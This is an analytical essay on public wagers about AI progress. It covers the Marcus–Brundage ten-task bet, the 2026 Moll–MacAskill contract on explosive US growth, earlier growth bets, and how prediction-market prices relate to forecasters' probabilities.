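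If Musk had accepted, that wouldn't have proved much either. Marcus thinks Musk's forecasts help raise his companies' share prices. If Marcus is right, Musk could have treated a $1 million loss as a small advertising expense.

Musk's record as a forecaster is easier to assess than his sincerity. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of published forecasts, Taylor grades Musk's 2024 prediction as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge.

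### Why sincere people decline

Scott Sumner, the economist who asked how Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky differed from a loan, gave his own reasons for not betting in a December 2024 post for Econlib:

- He was old enough to care much more about his time and peace of mind than about money, and a $50 win would change nothing.
- He knew that he would pay if he lost but not that a stranger would, which tilted any such bet against him.
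- Accepting one challenge would bring more from hostile readers, some of them too vague to settle, and refusing those would bring taunts.
- Large sums belonged to his wife as well, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics.
- He disliked contests over who was the best forecaster, because he thought economics was about choosing good policies.

One of Sumner's examples is unusually clear because he had published his probabilities. Before the 2024 US election he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. The betting markets, as he recalled, gave 60–65% and 25–30%. By his own estimate, a $1,000 bet on the popular vote at a price of 27.5% would have made him an average profit of about $818. Trump won both, but Sumner hadn't bet, because he couldn't face working out how the markets operated and opening an account. It would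 have been wrong to take his failure to bet as a sign of doubt.

Some readers weren't persuaded. One pointed out that trolls can post nonsense for free, so asking them to bet should reduce the aggravation. Another thought bets were best made between friends for trivial sums, with bragging rights as the real stake, which avoids the problem of payment. This reader valued such bets mainly as a way to sharpen one's reasoning. Agreeing on exact terms often reveals that the friends don't disagree after all, and checking the result can expose a mistaken theory that one of them would otherwise have kept.

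An observer can learn more from silence when these excuses don't apply. Caplan has made several dozen bets and plainly enjoys them. If he ignored a challenger who could pay and who offered him good odds on something he had just forecast, by a measure he had already accepted, his readers should wonder how firmly he believed it. Repeating the forecast afterward would give them more reason to wonder. A refusal with reasons is more useful than silence, because the challenger can change the disputed term and ask again. Musk never replied to Marcus, who had invited him to help settle the ground rules. Indifference would explain that silence, but an objection to the five criteria would not.

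The silence of a large group is different, because excuses such as a reluctant spouse won't apply to everyone. Caplan observed in 2026 that although Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples", nobody else had tried to make the same bet in the nine years before Colbourn did. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have hundreds of unrelated reasons, but they can share one. In this case any of them who could borrow cheaply had a better deal available at a bank. (The 2022 bet on AI milestones also found only two takers, but they used up all the money on offer.)

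### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Brundage published their bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took ten tasks from Marcus's earlier challenges but left out physical ones such as cooking, so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
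3. Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction.
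8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI has to do the seventh, eighth and ninth tasks with little or no human involvement. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

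Brundage is backing the event, so the break-even probability is

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 90.9%

On the usual reading of a bet, his acceptance implies he gave AI more than a 90.9% chance of managing eight tasks in three years. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89% chance, including the Nobel-caliber discovery. His other statements also suggest high confidence, though less precisely. Taylor quotes his 2025 forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", which he called very rough.

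Marcus's acceptance implies only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 90.9%. Someone who put it at 90% should still have taken Marcus's side, for an average gain of $2,000 − $1,800 = $200. In their announcement, the two men noted that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and do not indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and they advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

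Marcus's even-money offers to Musk imply a tighter limit of 50%, but he expected Musk to ignore them, so making them carried little risk. Suppose someone in his position privately gave Musk's side a 60% chance of winning the $1 million bet. That person would lose an average of $200,000 if Musk accepted, but with only a 7% chance of acceptance, the average loss from making the offer would be $14,000.

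A forecast that Marcus published without betting on it is more informative. According to Taylor, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI had reliably solved none. Taylor graded the prediction correct.

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected Marcus to beat Brundage but to lose the bet that Musk had ignored. The 54 forecasters on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. That is close to the condition he had set Musk in 2022, although the question's title doesn't mention the single-system rule. At 96%, accepting the $500,000 offer would have gained Musk $460,000 on average.

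### Donations that both men will make anyway

Brundage pledged to donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 whoever wins, so the bet puts less at risk than the $20,000 suggests. The winner decides where all $22,000 goes. They said they meant the bet to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make anyone money.

The pledge makes losing much less costly, though it doesn't change the break-even probability, since Brundage still risks control of ten dollars for every one he could gain. Suppose he thought a dollar would do 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him $400. If he privately saw only a 50% chance of winning, the bet would cost him an average of $1,800, compared with $9,000 if the loser paid the winner in cash. If both men favored the same charity, the outcome would cost neither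 of them anything.

Brundage mainly risks his reputation, and the 10:1 odds matter a great deal to that risk. Someone who gave AI a 90.9% chance of completing eight tasks gave failure only 9.1%, while the early Metaculus forecasters gave it 83%. If AI falls short, that result will have been about nine times as probable by their estimate as by his, and if AI succeeds, about five times as probable by his as by theirs. Either result would be much stronger evidence about a forecaster than the olympiad gold medal was about Yudkowsky and Christiano. An onlooker can't score Marcus the same way, because his side of the bet is compatible with giving AI any chance of success from zero to 90.9%.

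The bet made financial sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 90.9% chance of winning. But someone who expected to give $20,000 to charity anyway might accept poor odds to start a public conversation. The published terms don't rule that out, although the note about his "strong confidence" makes it less likely.

### Judging "Pulitzer-caliber"

The two men will agree on a panel of judges to decide who has won. The judges have broad discretion and can consult anyone they like, spend months on the decision, and rule on how general the AI systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the terms allow some tailoring to each task.

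The judges have to decide whether a task is technically feasible by the end of 2027, so Brundage can get credit for a task that nobody has attempted if it would have taken about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids a weakness in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, in which several milestones depended on someone publishing a result in the right form. But the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done if someone had built it.

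Readers of Marcus and Brundage quickly found other gaps. One observed that a company could select a single legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases. The terms for code and novels include the word "reliably", but those for books and screenplays do not, so the judges must decide whether one excellent book out of a thousand attempts is enough. Christiano had excluded that kind of selection from his olympiad bet. Another reader noted that a compiler is much harder to write than a website, and that 10,000 lines of one programming language can express far more than 10,000 lines of another.

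A third reader proposed a blind test for the books and screenplays. Judges would read AI works mixed with human ones, and AI would pass if they placed one of its works among the prizewinners. Blind judging would at least remove any prejudice against machines. But prize juries often disagree about human books, so the result could depend heavily on who the judges were.

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording of the mathematics task, which covered "arbitrary" proofs. After he discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had devised the task, the terms were narrowed to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or reachable with a limited amount of extra reading. The announcement left the number of extra pages to be decided later. AI has to convert all 20 of 20 papers. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper has only a 36%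 chance of doing that, and one with a 99% chance on each has an 82% chance. This criterion is clearer than "Oscar-caliber", but it may have made the task harder in practice.

Giving judges broad discretion is still a reasonable choice for a bet about general intelligence, because an AI system can pass a narrow numerical test without having the general ability in dispute, and human judges may notice that. But discretion also makes the judges' own views matter more. Early in 2026, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, attacked an essay in *Nature* which claimed that AGI already existed. The paper accepted that language models had solved some open problems in mathematics, but argued that success on individual tasks doesn't amount to general intelligence. Judges who agreed with the *Nature* essay might rule differently on the same systems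 from judges who agreed with Marcus.

Brundage's odds left little room for uncertainty about how the panel would rule. Even if he had been certain that AI would be capable of eight tasks, a 10% chance that the panel would disagree would have cut his chance of winning to 90%, slightly below what he needed to break even.

### The ten tasks in 2026

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He has a stake in the answer and will not be one of the judges. Taylor had been slightly more generous about the end of 2025, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the ten.

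The novel-reading task looks closest to being met, at least on a lenient reading of the terms. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would manage it before 2030 at 99%. A strict judge could still require AI to do this reliably across many new books.

The film task is contested. It requires watching video and recognizing jokes, and a summary fails if it contains anything that didn't happen. Ambiguous endings needn't be an obstacle, because Marcus told a reader he would accept an answer that said the question was hard and gave arguments for each side.

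Biographies and legal briefs are contested for a similar reason. Language models write both fluently, so the dispute is about how often they invent facts or cases. Marcus's first complaint in September 2026 was that AI systems still make things up. AI should already pass if the judges ask for one good example, but it is far from clear that it would pass if they ask for consistent accuracy over hundreds of documents.

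The code task is contested too. Raj describes OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used software tool. That takes considerable programming skill, but it doesn't show that AI can turn a non-expert's description into 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Experienced human programmers rarely manage that either, so the result may depend on how strictly the judges interpret "bug-free".

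The video game task is unresolved. Because it covers "almost any new video game," the judges would need to see a system learn a wide range of unfamiliar games within hours, not just one popular title or one set of puzzles.

For the proofs, the best recent evidence comes from another of Litt's bets. After an online discussion in March 2025, Besiroglu bet him that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. The odds were 3:1 in Besiroglu's favor, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, about three and a half years before the deadline. Besiroglu had lost his 2022 bet by underestimating AI.

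Litt's concession makes the proof task look much more achievable than it did when the two men wrote the terms. But the task requires translating 20 papers by other people into formal language without a single failure, which is different from writing a good paper, so it remains contested.

The concession is also relevant to the discovery task, since a publishable theorem is original research. But a Nobel-caliber discovery is a much higher standard, and the panel will have months to decide whether a result has changed its field, a judgment Nobel committees often wait decades to make. One reader thought a specialized system such as AlphaFold might qualify, because its developers had just won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. But people chose that problem and built AlphaFold to solve it, which is hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement". The discovery task remains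 open, as do the tasks of writing books and screenplays.

Brundage needs AI to complete eight tasks, and the list has only seven without those three, so he can't win without at least one of them. Several readers objected that a system able to write prizewinning books or make Nobel-caliber discoveries would be well beyond the ordinary idea of AGI. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI matches most people at most intellectual work by the end of 2027.

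## The 2026 bet on explosive economic growth

The US government publishes an official measure of economic growth, but nobody publishes one of general intelligence, which is why Marcus and Brundage need a panel of judges. Many people who expect AGI soon also expect it to make the economy grow several times faster, and on 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on this in a post on X. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, suggested terms the same day. By 16 August five people had agreed on a contract, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

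MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person, the country's output per head after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. The contract consists of three separate bets:

| Backs fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
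| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The odds are the same in all three, so the break-even probability of fast growth is

60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

At an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year, output per person takes about seven years to rise by 15%, nearly as long as the bet lasts. According to *AI's phony war?* in Faster, Please!, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of under 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, among the most optimistic of the big banks, projects only slightly more than 2%.

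### The contract, clause by clause

For any quarter, the contract measures growth like this:

growth = (GDP per person in that quarter / previous peak) − 1

The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. This clause, which Moll posted on 15 August, stops the fast-growth side from winning on a recovery from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and is back at 100 a year later. It has grown by 17.6% in that year, but its growth under the contract is zero because it has only returned to its previous peak.

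The figures come from a single series published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. Naming the series prevents an argument about whether GDP misses some of what AI produces, a question economists are already debating. If AI creates a great deal of value that the BEA doesn't count, MacAskill's side still loses. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper in which economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada find that the American "AI economy" is growing by about 2,000% a year and try to explain why GDP barely shows it.

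MacAskill asked for the population figure to include only humans. Without this clause, his side could lose the bet if statisticians changed how they define a person. Counting a billion AI systems alongside about 340 million Americans would cut GDP per person by about three-quarters. MacAskill takes such a future seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he asked what a good society with "trillions of AI beings" would look like.

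The remaining clauses deal with settlement and payment:

- **Early settlement.** The fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, so nobody has to wait until 2034 for money they won in 2030. Later revisions to the data can't reopen the bet.
- **Close calls.** If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Otherwise a first estimate of 15.1% could settle the bet for good and then turn out to be 14.8%.
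- **Inflation indexing.** Payments rise with consumer prices from August 2026. With 3% inflation and no indexing, $40,000 paid at the end of 2033 would buy only what about $32,000 buys now.
- **No escrow.** The bettors rely on one another's reputations, which leaves some counterparty risk but lets them keep their stakes invested.
- **Arbitration.** A neutral third party decides if the result is ambiguous or the BEA abandons the series.

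The arbitration clause is the weakest, because the bettors haven't chosen the arbiter and might have to do so in the middle of a dispute. The contract also has no provision for a bettor's death. The early settlement clause slightly favors the fast-growth side. For example, if the BEA revises its growth figure for a quarter in 2031 from 14% to 16%, that side wins, but a revision from 16% to 14% wouldn't undo a win.

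The negotiation also helped to clarify what Moll and MacAskill disagreed about. Each ruled out a result that would have settled the bet without bearing on their argument, and neither abandoned the deal over the other's objection. If MacAskill had refused to accept official GDP, the two might have discovered that they disagreed more about statistics than about AI. They sensibly did not require that AI cause the growth. Economists could argue for years about AI's share of a boom, and it is hard to think of many other ways for output per person to rise by 15% in a year, apart from mobilization for a major war.

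### What a dollar is worth in each world

The contract calls 20% the "implied probability of the fast-growth scenario". That is true only if a dollar matters equally to the bettors whether or not the economy takes off. The indexing clause keeps a dollar's purchasing power constant, but how much someone needs the money also depends on how rich they are.

Suppose a dollar in the fast-growth world is worth m times as much to a bettor as a dollar in the ordinary one. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4, and gives fast growth a probability of p, has an average gain of

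4m × p − (1 − p)

This is zero when

p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

The table shows the result for three values of m. The examples assume that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the bettor.

| m | Break-even probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Fast growth would make the bettor twice as rich |
| 1 | 20% | Fast growth would leave the bettor's wealth unchanged |
| 2 | 11% | Fast growth would make the bettor half as rich |

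Someone whose only gain from the boom was a 15% rise in income, matching the average, would have an m of about 0.87 and a break-even probability of 22%, so the correction can be small. Early settlement helps keep it small, because the winners collect near the start of the boom rather than a decade into it. The correction is much larger for someone whose savings are mostly in AI shares. It has the opposite sign for someone who would lose their job to AI, since average income can rise while many people get poorer.

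The people betting against fast growth have their own values of m, and for them the formula gives the highest probability they can accept. As a result, two people could make this bet without disagreeing about the probability at all. Imagine that someone in MacAskill's position has an m of 2, someone in Moll's has an m of 0.5, and both put fast growth at exactly 20%. Measured in ordinary-world dollars, their average gains are:

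- fast-growth side: 20% × $40,000 × 2 − 80% × $10,000 = $8,000
- other side: 80% × $10,000 − 20% × $40,000 × 0.5 = $4,000

Both should accept, because each would be using the bet as a hedge.

### MacAskill's charity

If MacAskill loses, he will pay Moll $10,000 in cash. If he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety, AI governance or other threats to humanity's survival. His m therefore depends on how much good a dollar could do at such a charity during explosive growth.

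He had discussed almost the same question a few weeks earlier in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, the research group where he works. He argued that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up further progress in AI, rather than before it. One reason was that investments might return 10 to 100 times their value in the meantime. That doesn't affect m, because it gives a donor more dollars without making each dollar more useful. But he also expected AI workers to remove the difficulty of hiring people, and thought donors who adapted quickly would find "crazy philanthropic bargains". If a dollar did twice as much good as a result, m would be 2 and his break-even probability would be 11%.

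*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply published a week before the bet, implies a much lower m. She pointed out that many Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders have already promised to give money away. If AI companies boom, these donors will have far more to give, and any one donation will matter less. In her example, a billion dollars given now might be half of a year's philanthropic funding, while ten billion given after a tenfold boom would be 1%. If AI charities were so well funded in the fast-growth world that a dollar did only a tenth as much good there, m would be 0.1 and the break-even probability would be 71%.

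Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher in a passage that a reader posted beneath her article. He argued that by then humanity would either have lost already or be winning with plenty of money, and that the best opportunities to influence the outcome would have passed. Carol N partly defended MacAskill, explaining that he thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money might still do a lot of good even at that late stage.

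The bet's timing strengthens the case for a low m, because the BEA can only report a 15% rise after it has happened, when an intelligence explosion would probably be well under way. Forethought also says that MacAskill's own case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and $40,000 is small by the standards of the charities he named. His real break-even probability could easily be above 20%, but an observer can't work it out from the contract.

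### Earlier bets on growth

Matthew Barnett, who lost the 2022 bet on AI milestones by being too skeptical, took the optimistic side in two growth bets the following year. His opponents were Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance that AGI would transform growth by 2043, and Bryan Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Caplan calls his later bet with Holden Karnofsky "feast or famine" because Karnofsky wins if the world economy becomes either much larger or much smaller.

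| Bettors, with the one backing the event first | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 16.7% |
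| MacAskill's side and Moll's | US output per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

The 30% threshold matches a definition of explosive growth that Tom Davidson used in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. MacAskill's side needs only half that rate, and in one country rather than the whole world, but the growth must happen in less than eight years.

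Barnett's bets handle the changing value of money differently. Both set the stakes in shares, so the loser pays whatever the original sum would be worth if it had gone into an S&P 500 index fund in July 2023. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be trivial by 2043. If the shares are worth r times as much in the fast-growth world as in the ordinary one, the break-even probability becomes

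1 / (1 + 4rm)

If fast growth doubles the value of the shares (r = 2) and halves the importance of a dollar to Barnett (m = 0.5), the two effects cancel and the break-even is again 20%. Indexing to consumer prices, as MacAskill and Moll did, doesn't offset that drop in importance.

Karnofsky wins his bet in either a very rich world or a very poor one. At 3% growth a year, world output would reach about 1.8 times its starting level in twenty years. If Karnofsky's wealth moved in line with world output, and every doubling of it were worth the same to him, his break-even probability would be about 31% if he could win only through a fourfold rise, and about 5% if he could win only through a collapse. An observer can therefore learn little about his confidence from his acceptance without knowing which outcome he had in mind. One of Caplan's readers gave Karnofsky about a 10% chance of winning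 and attributed a big fraction of it to war, which might have nothing to do with AI.

A fourfold rise in twenty years also requires only steady growth of 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky could win even if no single year came close to Barnett's threshold.

Unlike Moll's bet, which uses an official series, Karnofsky and Caplan's requires world output to reach the threshold "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan decides whether it plausibly has. He promised to count production that official figures might leave out, such as goods that AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes. One reader asked about a boom that GDP understates because AI has made everything cheap. Another answered that extra output should count only if people want it, so a thousandfold increase in zucchini would count only up to the amount the world could use. Moll's contract settles these difficulties with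 GDP in advance, against the side betting on fast growth. Karnofsky is better protected against bad statistics, but he has to trust Caplan's judgment.

Caplan argued against Barnett that a technology always runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. The bet only requires output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, a rise of 30%, which Caplan may have misread as a rise of 130%. If so, his acceptance is uncertain evidence of what he thought about 30% growth. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 37 forecasters together gave him an 84% chance of winning, slightly above the 80% he needs to break even.

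### The charge of timidity

Some months before Moll's proposal, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he gave about 60% odds to an intelligence explosion that would push GDP growth well above 10% a year, and maybe above 100%. A reader asked whether he would bet on any prediction for the period before 2028. He said he would bet on US growth of at least 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years, but was less sure about anything before 2028. Readers then worried about rebounds from recessions, and one suggested measuring growth from the previous all-time high, as Moll's contract does.

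Another reader thought the offer absurdly timid. The author had cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human researchers within a couple of years, and had illustrated his argument with a 95-trillion-fold increase in AI research capacity over a decade. Yet he would bet only that economic growth would reach 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. The reader suggested that the author was extremely averse to risk, didn't believe what he had written, or had left out caveats about when the growth would come.

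The author replied that *AI 2027* was written by people who disagreed with each other about dates, one of whom had a median closer to 2031. He said the 95-trillion figure was an example of how exponential growth works, not a forecast. He wouldn't be shocked if the explosion took a decade or so, and he would probably put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%.

His reply largely confirms the third explanation. He could sincerely give explosive growth a 60% chance and still refuse an even-money bet on 2029, because the 60% can be spread over many years. If he meant 60% over fifteen years, and the chance of explosive growth beginning was the same each year until it did, the chance would be only about 22% over the first four years and 39% over the first eight.

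But the critic had found a real gap between the tone of the article and the forecast behind it. A reader told that an explosion was coming "soon" with 60% probability would probably not have guessed that the author put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%. The offer also named no odds, so it implied no particular probability. By the end, the critic was asking a much better question: what was the lowest chance of 10% growth in 2029 that the author considered plausible, and how much would he stake at those odds? On the assumptions above, the author should have been happy to stake $1,000 against $4,000 on 10% growth within eight years.

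MacAskill has argued that AI may compress a century of progress into a decade. If output kept pace, growth would average about 22% a year. He bet on only a single year of 15%, at odds that let him break even with a 20% chance of winning. These terms are weak evidence of timidity, because people sensibly take better odds than they need, as Remmelt's crash bet showed, and technological progress can run well ahead of GDP.

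### AGI without explosive growth

The bet tests a chain of claims: that AI will become able to do most human work, that businesses will adopt it quickly, that nothing else will hold production back, and that the effects will show up in GDP by 2033. A short AI timeline concerns only the first claim, so someone with a longer timeline can have more reason to bet on explosive growth. Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will exist by 2030, but sees a 25% chance that it would then produce a year of 15% growth by 2033, has a 20% chance of winning and no reason to bet. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 only a 30% chance, but is 80% sure that the growth would follow in time, has a 24% chance of winning and should take MacAskill's side.

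Informed people disagree strongly about the later steps. In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu, Barnett's partner in the 2022 bet, debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10–20%.

Clancy's main argument uses a model in which technological progress requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, the other half still take people as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers doubles the number of people on the remaining tasks, so progress becomes twice as fast, which is far from explosive. Clancy added that electricity, chemistry and computers each transformed the world while American growth stayed at about 2%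 a year. Explosive growth would require either much faster automation than ever before or machines that do every task.

Besiroglu accepted that this was probably so, but expected that both conditions could be met. Digital workers run on chips, and companies can build more chips far faster than a population can raise children. He calculated that AI could raise output at least tenfold even if it could not do a quarter of all tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to this view, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation.

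Forecasters are divided too. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 166 people gave a 60% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. That leaves a 40% chance of no such year, and if AGI were built in 2028, the fifteen years would end a decade after the deadline of Moll's bet. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about growth up to 2030. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly. These are typical forecasts, so they don't rule out a small chance of 15% growth.

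So AGI may still have arrived on schedule even if MacAskill loses. A win would be much more informative, because such growth would be very hard to explain without extremely capable AI.

### Reactions since August

Alex Tabarrok, who had written in 2012 that a bet is a tax on bullshit, reprinted the terms in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. He thought neither side was bluffing, called the disagreement "genuine and important", and said he would side with Moll. The stakes support his view that both sides were sincere, particularly in Ho's case. If Ho privately gave fast growth a 40% chance and valued money equally in both worlds, his two bets would lose him $50,000 on average. If MacAskill privately gave it 5%, he would lose $7,500 on average, which is less than Ho's loss but still a lot to pay to feign a belief.

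The wider argument about growth continued without much reference to the bet. In September Vasco Grilo, who had bet Greg Colbourn that AI would not kill everyone, reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with the researcher Damon Binder. Grilo thought Binder had shown that AGI could set off an industrial explosion but had said very little about how likely one was.

In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that the figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in an Anthropic model and is not a prediction. In that scenario AI does nearly all knowledge work, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Even this might not win the bet, which is about output per person. If the population grew by 0.5%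 a year, GDP per person would grow by about 14.4%, just below the range for close calls. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. MacAskill would lose the bet in that scenario, although many people would say that AI had transformed the world.

The same month, *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an article by an Oxford academic in The Korea Times, called 10–15% growth an illusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted growth in that range for the United States, but MacAskill would lose the bet at nearly any rate within it. The academic argued that AI could do little for care work, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. MacAskill would win if that rise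 came within a year, but spread over five years it would add about 3.7% a year, and Moll would win easily.

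## Prediction markets, interest rates and personal finances as indirect bets on AI timelines

Many people take a position on AI timelines by trading on an exchange, buying bonds or deciding how much to save. Unlike the people in the growth bet, they don't choose an opponent or sign terms. These choices involve far more money than any wager between economists, but it is harder to infer anyone's beliefs from them.

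### From a price to a probability

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An exchange can create one by pairing, say, a trader who will pay 40 cents for "yes" with another who will pay 60 cents for "no". The exchange holds the dollar and later gives it to whoever was right. The break-even probability for this bet is 40%. Traders who think the event is more likely than that push the price up by buying "yes", and those who think it is less likely push it down by buying "no".

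If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to each trader, the price settles at the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. For example, a trader with $3,000 who gives the event a 20% chance and a trader with $1,000 who gives it 60% would produce a price of 30 cents. This result supports reading a price as a crowd's probability, which works reasonably well for events that are settled soon, such as a football game on Sunday.

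### The price floor on distant events

Suppose everyone on an exchange is certain that an event won't happen in the next four years. "No" costs 90 cents, so a buyer is sure to gain 10 cents, or 11%. But if the buyer can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the same 90 cents would grow by 17% in that time. "No" is worth buying only at 85.5 cents or less, so the price of "yes" can stay at 14.5 cents although nobody believes in the event. In general, the lowest price to which such traders will push "yes" is

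1 − 1 / (1 + r)ᵀ

where r is the yearly return available elsewhere and T is the number of years to settlement. The floor doesn't lift a price by itself, since somebody still has to want "yes". But a few enthusiasts can hold the price there, because correcting them doesn't pay.

An exchange can lower the floor by paying interest on open positions. The last column of the table shows the effect of paying 3.5% a year when traders could earn 4% elsewhere.

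| Years to settlement | No interest, 4% elsewhere | No interest, 7% elsewhere | 3.5% interest, 4% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 49.2% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 42.3% | 61.2% | 6.5% |

The large brokerage Interactive Brokers pays interest on the current value of a position at the US federal funds rate minus half a percentage point, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a post by an adviser to the play-money site PlayMoney. The adviser calculates that a trader still needs an edge of about 20% over ten years to match traditional investments. Half a point a year compounds to only about 5% over that period, so the estimate must assume investments that earn more than the federal funds rate, such as shares.

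Loans have a similar effect. Manifold, the play-money site, has sometimes lent traders part of their stakes without interest. If the site lends traders half the price of "no" until settlement, the floor in the four-year example falls from 14.5% to 7.8%.

A market on an unlikely event also requires far more money from one side. When "yes" trades at 2 cents, its buyer risks 2 cents to gain 98, while the buyer of "no" ties up 98 cents to gain 2. Skeptics therefore need 49 times as much capital as believers to take the other side of their bets.

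### Extinction at 30%

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, once showed a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A "No" share cost 70% of what it would pay out if humanity survived, so it offered a 43% return over five years, or 7.4% a year. Play money can't earn interest in a savings account, but a good forecaster could easily beat 7.4% by betting on questions that settled within weeks. Such a trader had no reason to correct the price, even if they thought it was absurd.

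A more basic flaw in the extinction contract was that nobody could collect on "yes" after extinction, so buyers of "yes" could profit only by selling to someone else at a higher price. For them, the contract was what Manifold traders call a "stonk", which never settles and is worth only what the next person will pay.

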